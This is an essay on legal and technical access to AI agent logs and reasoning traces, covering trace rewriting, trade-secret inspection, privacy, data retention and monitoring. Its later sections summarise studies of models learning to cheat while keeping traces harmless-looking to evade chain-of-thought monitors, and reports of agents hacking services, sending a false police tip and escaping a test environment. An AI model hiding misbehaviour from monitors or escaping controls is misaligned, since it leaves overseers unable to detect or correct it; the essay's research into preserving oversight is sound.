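Some researchers hope to let people read traces without helping rivals train models on them. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that removes the passages in which a model talks to itself and reorders its intermediate conclusions. People can still follow the reasoning, but models trained on it learn less. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrote the traces, which reduced the accuracy of models trained on them by up to 61.3% without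 making the original model's answers less accurate.

Rewritten traces might be a good replacement for the summaries customers get now, but they would be poor evidence, because the rewriting can remove what an investigator is looking for. For example, a rewriting program might well delete the word "Close" from the baker's trace.

The September advisory creates a similar problem by recommending that AI companies "subtly alter responses" to users they suspect of distillation. If a provider wrongly suspected the bank, the bank's log could contain text the provider had altered, and an auditor could not tell. A provider that alters responses should keep the originals and a record of each change.

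### How to inspect a secret without publishing it

In 1979 the US Supreme Court said there was "no absolute privilege for trade secrets", and federal judges can order a company to disclose one under restrictions. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive leaves in place laws that require companies to disclose trade secrets to courts and public authorities in the public interest.

American courts usually protect trade secrets in lawsuits with a protective order, like the one in Airbnb's case against Tillman. If one AI company sued another, the order could let outside lawyers and independent experts read the traces but exclude the rival's engineers. An order in the baker's case could be less strict because she is not building a language model.

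A judge can also read the material privately and decide what the other side should see. The Court of Justice set out a similar balancing procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Private review would work well for the baker's trace, which a judge could read in a few minutes. For 1,300 long transcripts, the judge would need an independent expert, and the baker's side could not point out what the expert had missed.

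Secure reading rooms are more practical for large collections. In American patent cases, experts often inspect source code on a computer with no internet connection and can print only limited extracts. A room for reading agent records would also need analysis software. METR relied heavily on AI to read its transcripts and could not have done the same work with only a screen and a notepad. The provider could install approved software on the machine and check only what leaves the room.

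Who hosts the inspection also matters. In the New York copyright cases, OpenAI let the news organisations search its training data on dedicated virtual machines. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased search results from one of the machines, after their own team had spent more than 150 hours searching. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the way it had been organised. An independent host, or at least a backup that the inspectors control, would reduce the risk of such losses.

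Redaction is useful when only part of a record is secret. The provider could remove a passage about its refusal rules and leave the passage about the roadworks. But a company that makes its own redactions can also remove embarrassing material, as the disputes over evaluators' reports show, so someone independent should be able to compare the redacted version with the original.

### Two defendants and the software used against them

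Courts have disagreed about how far secrecy can limit a person's ability to challenge a computer's conclusions. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after considering a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Its maker would not reveal how the program weighed different factors. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process because he could not check its accuracy.

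The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his argument. It reasoned that he could see the score and check the information behind it, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it required future reports to warn judges about the program's limits, including the secrecy of its method. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

A New Jersey appeals court took a different view in *State v. Pickett* (2021). Prosecutors had charged Corey Pickett with murder, relying partly on TrueAllele, a program that calculates how likely it is that a mixed DNA sample includes a particular person's DNA. His lawyers wanted an expert to examine the source code. The company that makes TrueAllele offered an inspection, but the expert could take only handwritten notes and would owe $1 million if the secrets got out. The program had about 170,000 lines of code, which the company's founder estimated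 would take one person eight and a half years to read.

The court ordered the prosecution to provide the code under a protective order. It held that the defence needed independent access to challenge the program's reliability, and noted that outside reviews had found faults in similar DNA software. The company's offer of inspection shows that the conditions attached to a right to read can make it nearly useless.

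COMPAS was one influence on a sentence, while TrueAllele produced evidence for a murder trial, where the prosecution had to show that TrueAllele's method was reliable. The baker's position is closer to Pickett's in one respect, because the agent's assessment was the whole basis for the refusal. But as a loan applicant, she does not have the constitutional rights of a criminal defendant. She is also asking for much less than either man did, since her trace is a few lines about one decision and would reveal very little about how the model works.

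The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that criminal courts should not recognise a trade-secret privilege. Such a privilege lets a company withhold relevant evidence or makes the defendant prove a special need for it, which is difficult without having seen it. Wexler mainly argues that courts do not need the privilege to protect companies, because defendants are rarely competitors, the ordinary rules already limit them to relevant material, and a protective order can stop them from passing it on. She also warns that companies would overuse the privilege to avoid scrutiny.

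The best reply is that protective orders sometimes fail, and a company cannot undo a leak. This objection is stronger for a program's entire source code, or for a million traces, than for one person's file. Wexler wrote about criminal cases, where someone's liberty is at stake, and a civil court could reasonably give more weight to the company's interests. Even so, most of her reasoning applies to the baker, who does not compete with the model provider and needs only a trace about herself.

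## Whose privacy is at risk when agent records are kept and shared?

The baker's trace is mostly about her, but much of the rest of her file is about other people. The bank's agent checked twelve months of cash flow by reading account statements that show what she pays her assistant, which café owes her money and how much her husband transfers to her each month. Anyone who receives the full file also receives data about these people, who didn't apply for a loan and probably don't know that an agent has read about them.

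Other agents' records can be more revealing. Suppose a man asks an email agent to find a date for a dinner party. The agent searches his inbox and reads a message in which a friend turns down an earlier invitation because she has chemotherapy that week. The activity log then contains her illness as part of a tool call's result, and the trace and a memory file may contain it as well. The man chose to let the agent read his email, but his friend had no say in it. If the agent belongs to his employer, the log could also show the employer that he was planning a dinner during working hours.

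### Personal data in reasoning traces

*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested how much personal data ends up in traces. The researchers invented 20 people and gave each one 26 personal details, such as a name, an age and health conditions. Each model acted as the person's assistant in eight situations, including booking a restaurant and booking a medical appointment. It had to decide whether to share a particular detail, such as the person's age, which a doctor may need to know but a restaurant doesn't. This made 4,160 test questions. The researchers also told the models to use placeholders instead of personal details in their reasoning.

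The models mostly ignored this instruction. Six of the eight reasoning models used at least one real detail in about half of their traces, and the other two did so in 19% and 78%. DeepSeek-R1 used placeholders most often, but in only 5% of its traces. About three-quarters of the leaks the researchers sampled were simple repetition; for example, when asked whether to share the user's age, the model began by writing it down.

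When Green and colleagues made three models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of answers that protected personal data rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of reasoning traces that used private details also rose, by about 12 points. Someone who checked only the answers would have thought that privacy had improved.

The models tested were open-weight, and most of the tests were single questions, not long agent tasks. The personal details were already in the prompt, so an auditor with the full log would see them anyway. The trace adds the most risk when an organisation protects its customer files carefully but lets more people read the traces, or when an outsider obtains only the trace. A simple attack that asked the models to repeat their reasoning revealed at least one extra personal detail in about a quarter of cases.

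*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) found the same problem with confidential records about third parties. Across four model families, 3% to 49% of complete replies revealed protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3 8B reduced leaks in the answers from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies leaked something in the answer, the trace or both. Another model repeated protected records in up to 32% of its replies to questions unrelated to personal data. Telling the models not to repeat such data in their reasoning made no significant difference.

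### Guesses that never reach the answer

Green and colleagues counted details that the models copied from the prompt. A trace can also contain guesses about people that are recorded nowhere else. Suppose the bank's agent sees a payment to a fertility clinic in the baker's statements and writes, "She may be planning a pregnancy and could work fewer hours. I must not take this into account." It then bases its decision on her cash flow alone. The refusal letter is the same as before, but the bank now holds a guess about the baker's health.

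EU law treats health data as especially sensitive and allows organisations to process it only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent. In *OT* (C-184/20, 2022), the Court of Justice held that this protection also covers data that reveals sensitive information indirectly, such as a partner's name that indicates a person's sexual orientation. In *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21, 2023), it added that the information need not be correct and that the company need not have set out to obtain it. The bank would therefore have trouble arguing that the guess isn't health data because the agent was wrong or ignored it.

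Keeping informal notes about people can also lead to large fines. In 2020 Hamburg's data protection authority fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million because managers had kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs. The notes came to light after a settings error made them visible across the company for a few hours. A similar error could expose an agent's scratch notes.

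Deleting the guess immediately would protect the baker's privacy, but it could also destroy evidence she needs. If she later suspected that the agent had refused her because she might become pregnant, the passage about the clinic would be her best lead.

### What the GDPR requires the bank to delete

Organisations can keep agent records under the GDPR, but Article 5 sets three limits. An organisation must collect personal data for a specific purpose and not reuse it for an incompatible one. It may hold only as much as the purpose requires, and it must not keep the data in identifiable form for longer than necessary. Article 5 also requires the organisation to be able to show that it follows these rules, which is hard to do without records.

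Being able to answer a complaint about a loan is a specific enough purpose, and the bank could use it to justify keeping the log, the agent's notes and perhaps the trace until the time limit for such complaints has passed. The bank would find it harder to justify keeping a screenshot of every page the agent opened, or the name of the baker's assistant. "It might be useful one day" is too vague to be a purpose. Where another law sets a minimum retention period for a record, the bank must keep that record for the full period, but the law doesn't justify keeping everything else in the file.

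A person can also need an organisation to keep data about them. Under Article 18, if the bank no longer needs the baker's data but she needs it for a legal claim, she can require the bank to store it and do almost nothing else with it. This helps her more than a right to deletion, provided she asks before the bank's normal deletion date.

Deletion can conflict with protection against tampering, because a hash chain fails its check even if the bank removed an entry to comply with the law. The bank can avoid this by storing the personal details separately and putting only their fingerprint in the chain, so that it can delete the details without breaking the chain. It should also add a random number to each entry before computing the fingerprint, and delete that number along with the details. Otherwise, someone could guess a short entry such as "one late payment", compute its fingerprint and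 see whether it matches.

### Zero data retention and who uses it

OpenAI offers zero data retention, under which it keeps no prompts or responses, only to approved business customers. Many customers who want it work in regulated industries such as banking, healthcare and law, where rules or contracts restrict who can see their files. Retention also matters to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI tests with secret questions. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the questions.

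OpenAI's zero-retention terms don't prevent all retention. OpenAI still keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. The terms don't cover agents that OpenAI hosts, so a bank that wants this protection has to run the agent's software itself. If the agent sends data to another company's tool, that company's retention policy applies.

Zero data retention also protects the bank more than the baker. It stops OpenAI from keeping her accounts, but the bank can keep them in its own logs for as long as the law allows. People with ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions can't get zero data retention.

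### How Private Safety Processing works

Zero data retention makes it harder for a provider to detect misuse that develops over several conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Together, the questions might be signs of a planned cyberattack, but a provider that has deleted the first conversation can't connect it to the second.

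OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, previewed a system called Private Safety Processing that is meant to solve this problem. OpenAI began to introduce it in stages on 22 September. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's reading of OpenAI's technical guide, adds details about storage. For a customer with its own storage, the system works like this:

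1. The customer's agent sends a request and the model answers. Automated checks examine this single exchange.
2. If a classifier refers the exchange for further review, or the system selects it as part of a sample, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's cloud storage. The customer must not delete this record for 30 days.
3. OpenAI keeps an index entry that shows where the record is, but no copy of it. If the customer manages its own encryption key, OpenAI can't decrypt the record with OpenAI's key alone.
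4. Software examines related exchanges together and looks for patterns of misuse.
5. If it finds one, OpenAI's staff see the type of alert and how serious it is. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to send OpenAI the content, for example to appeal against a suspension.

OpenAI has also developed a version in which the encrypted content stays on its own servers and the customer controls the keys. In both versions, OpenAI promises that its staff can't read the content. Its software still has to read it to find patterns, as *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* pointed out in early September. It also noted that neither company had published an independent audit of its design. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, suggests in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such systems could use remote attestation, in which a computer proves which software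 it is running. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

Suppose a hospital's agent sends patient files to the wrong address, and a regulator starts to investigate two weeks later. The regulator could learn from OpenAI whether there was an alert, its type and severity, and perhaps that the hospital had a stored record. It would have to get the content from the hospital. If the hospital had destroyed its key, the index entry would prove only that a record had existed.

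The system might also have stored nothing, because it keeps only exchanges that look suspicious and a sample of the rest. An honest mistake with an address may not look like misuse, and the baker's refusal almost certainly wouldn't. If it stored nothing, an investigator would have to rely after 30 days on whatever the deployer had logged.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS that Private Safety Processing detects abuse but does not give companies a forensic record, and that OpenAI never said it did (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). Gogia thinks zero data retention moves the work of preserving evidence from the provider to the customer.

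### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that in June 2026 the company started keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers that had zero data retention. To explain why, it gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Each version may look harmless or accidental on its own.

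By default, no Anthropic employee can read this data. If software flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log that they can't alter. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks".

In September Anthropic offered an alternative, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, under their own keys. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including a group representing the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reported that it entered public testing in late November.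 Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications.

| Arrangement | Who stores the content | How long | What the provider's staff can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, zero data retention | No one, unless the customer keeps its own logs | Not kept, apart from some flagged images | Those images |
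| OpenAI, Private Safety Processing with customer storage | Customer, for flagged and sampled exchanges | 30 days | Type and severity of alerts |
| Anthropic, standard terms for Fable 5.2 | Anthropic or the customer's cloud platform | 30 days, or longer if flagged | Flagged conversations, through approved reviewers |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with customer storage | Customer | 30 days | No routine human review by Anthropic |

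The two companies' approaches are now much closer. Under Anthropic's new system, alerts go straight to the customer, whose own staff investigate. This makes sense for a law firm with privileged documents, and it keeps the baker's accounts away from people who have no reason to see them. But if the bank's managers had told the agent to turn down applicants from poor districts, the alert would go to the bank itself, and an outside investigator would need the power to demand it.

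It is also unclear whether a court could obtain records held in customers' own storage in a lawsuit against a provider. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has addressed this question. OpenAI said that the 2025 order to preserve ChatGPT logs did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never kept their data. Someone suing OpenAI could try to subpoena those customers, but would first have to find out which ones had relevant records.

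### Redaction and limits on access

Redaction is the most obvious remedy, but it can make an agent less useful if it happens in the middle of a task. Green and colleagues stopped each model after it had finished reasoning, replaced the personal details with placeholders and then let it answer. On average, the answers became about 3 percentage points more private, but the models also shared about 8 points less of the information they should have shared. A bank can avoid this problem by leaving the agent's working copy alone and redacting only the copy it gives to an outsider.

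Redaction software also misses some personal details. If a program caught 95% of them and its misses were independent, it would have only about a 5% chance of removing every one from a trace that contained 60. Most models in the sovereign-model study reasoned in English and sometimes translated German, French or Italian records, and a program that searched for the original wording would miss the translation. Even if every name is removed, other details may identify someone, such as a mention of a bakery on Mill Street if there is only one there.

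Role-based access, which lets people open only the records they need for their job, limits the damage when redaction fails. A loan officer could open the baker's file but not every applicant's, and an engineer fixing a software fault could see tool errors but not the baker's bank statements. The organisation should log each time someone opens a record, as Anthropic does with its reviewers. Logging won't stop authorised people from misusing what they read, but it makes misuse easier to trace.

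### Deletion dates and holds

A fixed deletion date limits how much data a breach can expose, and a hold can suspend deletion when something goes wrong. For its most capable models, Anthropic deletes data automatically after at least 30 days unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it.

A hold works only if someone notices the problem before the records are deleted. If records were deleted after 30 days, a hold would have come too late for both the baker's complaint and the Medicare breach. The retention period should therefore reflect how long people usually take to discover the kind of harm an agent can cause, which is likely to be longer for a loan refusal than for deleted files.

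Holds can also be too broad. If the baker complains, the bank should preserve her file and the records needed to compare it with others, not every conversation its customers have had with an agent. It should also set a date for reviewing the hold, because people tend to forget data that no longer has a deletion date.

### Separate views of one record

Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each audience its own view of one record, which would also limit exposure because each view would contain only the evidence its reader needs. Every view would carry the same identifier for the action it describes, so that a later explanation stays linked to that action.

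For application 48213, the baker's view could include her figures, the note about her December accounts and the passage about the roadworks, but leave out her assistant's name. An auditor's view could cover several hundred applications, with codes in place of names. Both views would show the application number, so someone with access to both could notice if the bank told the baker that only cash flow had mattered while the auditor's view included the passage about roadworks.

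This is better than a single redacted file, but the full record still has to exist somewhere, so a thief could steal it. Someone also has to decide what each reader needs, and the baker can't easily ask for a passage she doesn't know about. Sometimes the most sensitive detail is also the evidence, as surnames would be in a test for ethnic discrimination.

Few designers seem to have worked through these problems publicly. Shi and DiFranzo found that only 9 of the 63 documents they examined clearly addressed privacy or surveillance concerns.

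### Staff who appear in the logs

An agent's log also contains information about the people who work with it. It can show when a loan officer started work, what they asked the agent, how often they overruled it and how many mistakes they made. Screenshots from an agent that uses an employee's computer may capture private messages. Some of these records are kept for years, such as the Claude Code session transcripts that are kept for six years.

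Better oversight of agents can mean closer surveillance of staff. Recording how long a loan officer had a file open before approving a refusal would help the baker show that the approval was a formality. It would also let a manager time every decision the officer makes. Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Chappidi and colleagues, who found that keeping records for accountability can change how people work, raise fears of surveillance and provoke resistance. Some staff might move awkward tasks to a personal chatbot account, which the employer doesn't log.

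European law limits this kind of monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer read an engineer's private messages on a work account and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of his right to private life, partly because the Romanian courts had not established whether the employer had warned him in advance about the monitoring and its extent. In December 2024, France's data protection authority fined a property company €40,000 for excessive monitoring, including software that measured inactivity and took regular screenshots of employees' screens. When the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems start to apply, employers will also have to inform staff before using such a system at work.

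The purpose limit in the GDPR is the most useful protection. If the bank collects approval times to check whether people really supervise its agent, it should not quietly reuse them to rank loan officers by speed. It could give auditors figures for whole teams and open an individual's records only when a particular decision is disputed. Keeping the log until then can also protect staff. If the bank blames a loan officer for turning the baker down, the log may be the officer's best evidence that the agent left the roadworks out of its summary.

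## Would a right to read scratch work make it less candid?

Bank staff who know that an auditor can read the log may choose their words more carefully. Some AI researchers worry that reasoning traces could change in a similar way if outsiders gain a right to read them. The argument has four steps:

1. Overseers read the trace.
2. Someone pays a price for what it says, such as a fine, a lost lawsuit or bad publicity.
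3. The writer adapts, and later traces leave out the kind of passage that caused trouble.
4. The traces no longer help overseers find misconduct.

Suppose the baker obtains a trace in which the agent guesses, from a payment to a fertility clinic, that she may be planning a pregnancy. She sues and the bank settles. A year later, the agent's traces never mention pregnancy, and nobody can tell whether it has stopped considering pregnancy or only stopped writing about it.

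### Expert witnesses, officials and pilots

US law already accepts a version of this argument for people. From 1993, the federal rules required expert witnesses to disclose the information they had considered, and many courts took this to include draft reports and letters from lawyers. The committee that later revised the rules found that lawyers and experts had adapted in wasteful ways. Some lawyers hired two experts, one to advise them in private and another to testify. Experts left less for opponents to find, even when this hindered their work.

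Since December 2010, Rule 26(b)(4) has protected experts' drafts and most of their communications with the lawyers who hired them. The other side still gets the final report and can question the expert about it. It can also find out what the expert was paid, which facts the lawyers supplied and which of the lawyers' assumptions the expert relied on. Critics of the change argued that drafts help show how far a lawyer has shaped an expert's opinion.

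Government officials have a similar protection, called the deliberative process privilege. In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), an environmental group requested two agencies' draft opinions on a proposed rule for industrial cooling systems under the Freedom of Information Act. The drafts concluded that the rule was likely to endanger protected species, and the government then changed the rule. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the agencies could withhold the drafts. SCOTUSblog's *Court favors deliberative-process privilege protections over FOIA transparency goals* explains that protecting officials' candour in preliminary discussions can outweigh the public interest in transparency. According to the Justice Department's *The Supreme Court's Exemption 5 Ruling*, the decision added no new factors to the existing test.

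The privilege covers the discussion before a decision, but not the decision itself. Under the Freedom of Information Act, it lapses when a document is 25 years old, and agencies can't use the Act to withhold documents from Congress. The bank's unsent offer of €25,000 resembles the agencies' drafts. Company auditors, by contrast, must keep drafts that contradict their conclusions and let regulators read them.

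The cockpit voice recorder is the most useful comparison, because investigators hear everything on it. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code bars the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, from releasing any part of a recording to the public. The NTSB's *Exemptions & Filing a FOIA Appeal* states this prohibition for people who request a tape. But the NTSB must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident.

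A passenger who sues the airline cannot normally get the recording either. A separate section of the U.S. Code requires a judge to listen to it in private first and decide that, for a fair trial, the published transcript is not enough and the recording is necessary. The judge must then limit its use to that case and, if it becomes evidence, seal it.

| Protection | What stays private | From whom | Who still has access |
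|---|---|---|---|
| Expert drafts | Drafts and most communications with lawyers | The opposing party | The expert's own side |
| Deliberative process privilege | Advice and drafts that precede a decision | The public, and opponents in court unless their need outweighs the privilege | The agency, and often Congress |
| Cockpit recorder | The recording and irrelevant parts of the transcript | The public and most litigants | Accident investigators, and a judge if necessary |

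The cockpit rules also limit how pilots' words can be used against them. The US aviation regulator does not use the recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences, and nobody can use the NTSB's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Pilots therefore have less reason to guard what they say, and they have to talk to each other to fly the plane anyway.

None of these protections is based on a measurement of how much candour it preserves. The account of experts' habits came largely from lawyers, who had their own reasons to want privacy. People may still write less when an opponent will read it, and people write part of an agent's record. For example, the log includes a loan officer's messages to the bank's agent, and the officer may well worry about who will read them.

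### What training does to a trace

A language model has no career or reputation to protect, and reading a stored trace does not change the model that wrote it. If the bank showed the baker's trace to a thousand auditors and then reran her application on the same model with the same prompt, the agent would be just as likely to mention the roadworks. However, training the model on the trace can change it.

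Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested the effect of basing part of that reward on the model's reasoning trace. Their model could cheat on its tasks, and a second model read its traces for signs of cheating. When the researchers penalised the first model for those signs, it learned to cheat while producing harmless-looking traces, according to the summary in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026).

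In a similar case, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026, *Monitorability Is Trainable*) trained a small open-weight model on programming problems, rewarding it for passing the visible tests and for getting past a monitor that read its traces. They then picked a version that often failed hidden tests without revealing this in its traces. The monitor caught only 1.4% of that version's cheating solutions.

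The obvious precaution is to reward only the final output, and Guan and colleagues say OpenAI aims to avoid strong training pressure directly on traces. But *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that this precaution can fail. In one experiment, a model received questions with the answer in a hint and lost reward if its reply mentioned the hint. The model also began mentioning the hint much less often in its ungraded trace, even though it still used it.

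The paper gives two reasons. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may apply the habit to everything it writes, including the trace. The answer also follows from the trace, so a safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking answer more likely, and training reinforces both. The researchers reduced the problem by having separate models write the trace and the answer, and by changing how training credited the trace for the answer. In the hint experiment, both fixes made the model worse at the task.

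Traces can become uninformative even when no one penalises suspicious words. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained pairs of models from the same starting point. One model in each pair earned rewards for doing the task as instructed, and the other for doing something different. In one task, the models had to score two chatbot responses that people had liked equally. The first model earned the most for equal scores, and the second for favouring a response from Google's Gemini over one from Anthropic's Claude.

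The second model learned to favour Gemini in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the base model. A monitor that read the traces scored at most 0.04 on g-mean², far worse than a coin toss. Across three tasks and three base models, the monitor flagged only 18% of the runs in which a model had cheated. Most of the content in the traces was still about the task in the prompt.

The baker faces a similar risk. If an agent's training happened to reward it for favouring applicants from certain districts, it could learn to do so while its traces discussed only cash flow. Keeping those traces secret would not have made them more candid.

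Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy. They had another model describe what the rewards seemed to favour, based on examples of the agent's work and the rewards it received. They then included this description in the prompt during training. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, and some traces stated the bias.

### Accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

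Companies that intend to keep traces out of the reward sometimes fail. OpenAI discovered that during part of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, the programs that scored the models' work had access to their traces. It found no clear sign that this made the models harder to monitor.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI, but described a kind of damage that OpenAI's tests could have missed. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in one of every thousand affected traces, and the scoring program marked down only those. The model could learn to leave such remarks out while its overall monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed concerning statements of this kind. Outsiders cannot easily improve on that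 guess, because the amount of training is commercially sensitive.

Anthropic made a similar mistake with Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, exposing traces to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* lists two earlier incidents, including a smaller error that affected Opus 4.6.

Redwood warns against focusing too much on these accidents, since training on outputs may do more damage. But the accidents do show that an auditor who relies on a clean trace should also ask how the developer trained the model. Otherwise, the auditor can't tell whether the trace is clean because the agent had nothing to hide or because it had learned what to leave out.

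### Can a model react to a reader without being penalised?

Like rewards, information about who is reading can make a model less candid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites a 2026 experiment by Haskins and colleagues, who trained models only on documents that described a monitor. The models learned to leave their misbehaviour out of their traces, although no one had punished them for including it.

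A legal right to read traces would produce many such documents, including the law itself, guidance on it and news reports about court cases. Developers train models on public text, so future models would probably learn that regulators read traces. It is unclear how much this would matter. Public text already includes much about trace monitoring, and the experiment used concentrated training on the subject, whereas a new law would add only a little to a very large body of training text.

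Models also differ in how well they can control their traces. OpenAI decided to report this ability, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. At the time, Korbak, Carroll and Baker thought it unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring. That judgment is less reassuring now, because GPT-6 Astra wrote much less when told that a monitor was reading.

A deployer can therefore make traces less informative without any training, by mentioning the auditors in the agent's instructions. A regulator could check for this by asking for the instructions along with the trace.

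### From a court judgment to a training reward

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that showing reasoning traces to users could put developers under pressure to train models to produce traces that "look safe", so as to avoid ordinary legal and reputational trouble. The paper, whose contributors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, makes no recommendation for or against showing traces to users.

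In the baker's case, the bank would pay the settlement, but only the model provider can retrain the model. The bank could still pass on the pressure in several ways:

- It could complain to the provider, which might then penalise any mention of pregnancy in training.
- It could switch to a rival model with blander traces, which would reward the rival for whatever made them bland.
- It could instruct the agent not to write about applicants' private lives, and perhaps never check whether the decisions changed.

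A provider might make traces less candid without grading them on purpose. Korbak and colleagues point out that people who rate a model's answers may give lower ratings if they can also see an awkward trace. Training on those ratings then discourages such traces. Developers who use traces to find and fix faults in their training tasks may also, over many rounds, select for models whose traces reveal less.

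How candid the scratch work remains depends heavily on what the court punishes. After its guess about the baker, the agent wrote that it must not take the pregnancy into account, and if it kept to that, it behaved properly. If the court held the bank liable for the words alone, it would penalise the bank for an agent that noticed an improper factor and set it aside, but not for one that silently marked her down. The provider's easiest response would be to remove such words from the scratch work.

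If the court instead examined how the agent treated applicants, for example by rerunning the baker's application with and without the payment to the clinic, deleting the passage would not help the bank. The provider would have to change the agent's decisions. The baker could still use the trace to identify which payment to remove in the rerun.

Punishing conduct still leaves some risk that traces will become less candid. A provider worried about discrimination claims might train the agent to write refusal letters that sound fair, and the experiments with output-only training suggest that this habit could spread to the traces. Better wording would be less useful for avoiding a penalty based on who gets loans than one based on how the letters read.

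The cockpit rules offer stronger protection, since they keep the most sensitive record out of most lawsuits. But such rules would hurt the baker more than they usually hurt a passenger. Accident investigators publish the relevant parts of the transcript, and a passenger's lawyers can use the wreckage and flight data, while the baker has only a two-line letter.

The training incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed were accidents, not reactions to lawsuits, so it is still a prediction that court judgments would lead developers to reward traces for looking harmless. Developers also have their own reason to resist that pressure. According to Guan and colleagues, OpenAI uses traces to detect misbehaviour by its own agents, and it would lose some of that ability if it trained the traces to look harmless. A company that expects large damages might still accept that loss.

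### Reasoning without readable text

A developer that wants to avoid embarrassing traces could also build a model that writes fewer traces, or none. Nearly all the leading models in 2025 were transformers, which pass each piece of text through a fixed series of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down as text and reads it again. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a transformer has to put at least some of its reasoning into words when a task needs a long enough chain of steps.

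Some newer designs feed the model's internal numbers back into it directly instead of having it reason in text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes such models as giving up a readable chain of reasoning for efficiency. GPT-6 Astra may already do some of this, if reports of its "looped" design are right.

A right to read traces could make these designs more attractive unless the law also required developers to produce something readable. A provider whose model reasoned in numbers could truthfully tell the baker that it had no readable trace to give her, and so avoid the disclosure required of a provider whose model reasoned in text.

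Those numbers can be partly interpreted. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* cites an experiment by Ramjee (2026) on a model with a deliberately planted fault. Ramjee could detect misaligned reasoning by analysing the model's internal numbers, even when its output looked fine. But this analysis requires white-box access, which the baker could not get.

*Suspicious Minds*, a Lawfare article by O'Keefe and Winter (2026), argues that progress in AI "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability" and that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. It begins with the incidents of summer 2026, including the Hugging Face break-in. In others, OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems, Anthropic agents sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini escaped from a test environment and then hacked several companies.

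Without a readable trace, it could be harder to decide who was at fault for the false tip. A log would record that an agent sent it, but investigators would also want to know whether the agent understood that the tip was false and that the police were real. A trace is one of the few places where they might find out. A right to demand such evidence is of little use if companies may build agents that don't leave any.

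### The price of readable reasoning

Preserving readable traces also takes computing power and time. Each word of reasoning adds to both, so developers train models to reason more briefly. Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b to write shorter traces and had an AI grader rate how complete and legible the traces were on a scale from 0 to 4. On difficult science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

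They then trained the model again, this time rewarding traces that made its answer easier to predict. This recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability and kept 80.2% of the reduction in trace length. If the first round of training had cut a typical trace from 1,000 tokens to 600, the second would have lengthened it to about 680. On competition mathematics, the second round recovered only 23.6% of the lost monitorability and kept 72.5% of the reduction in length.

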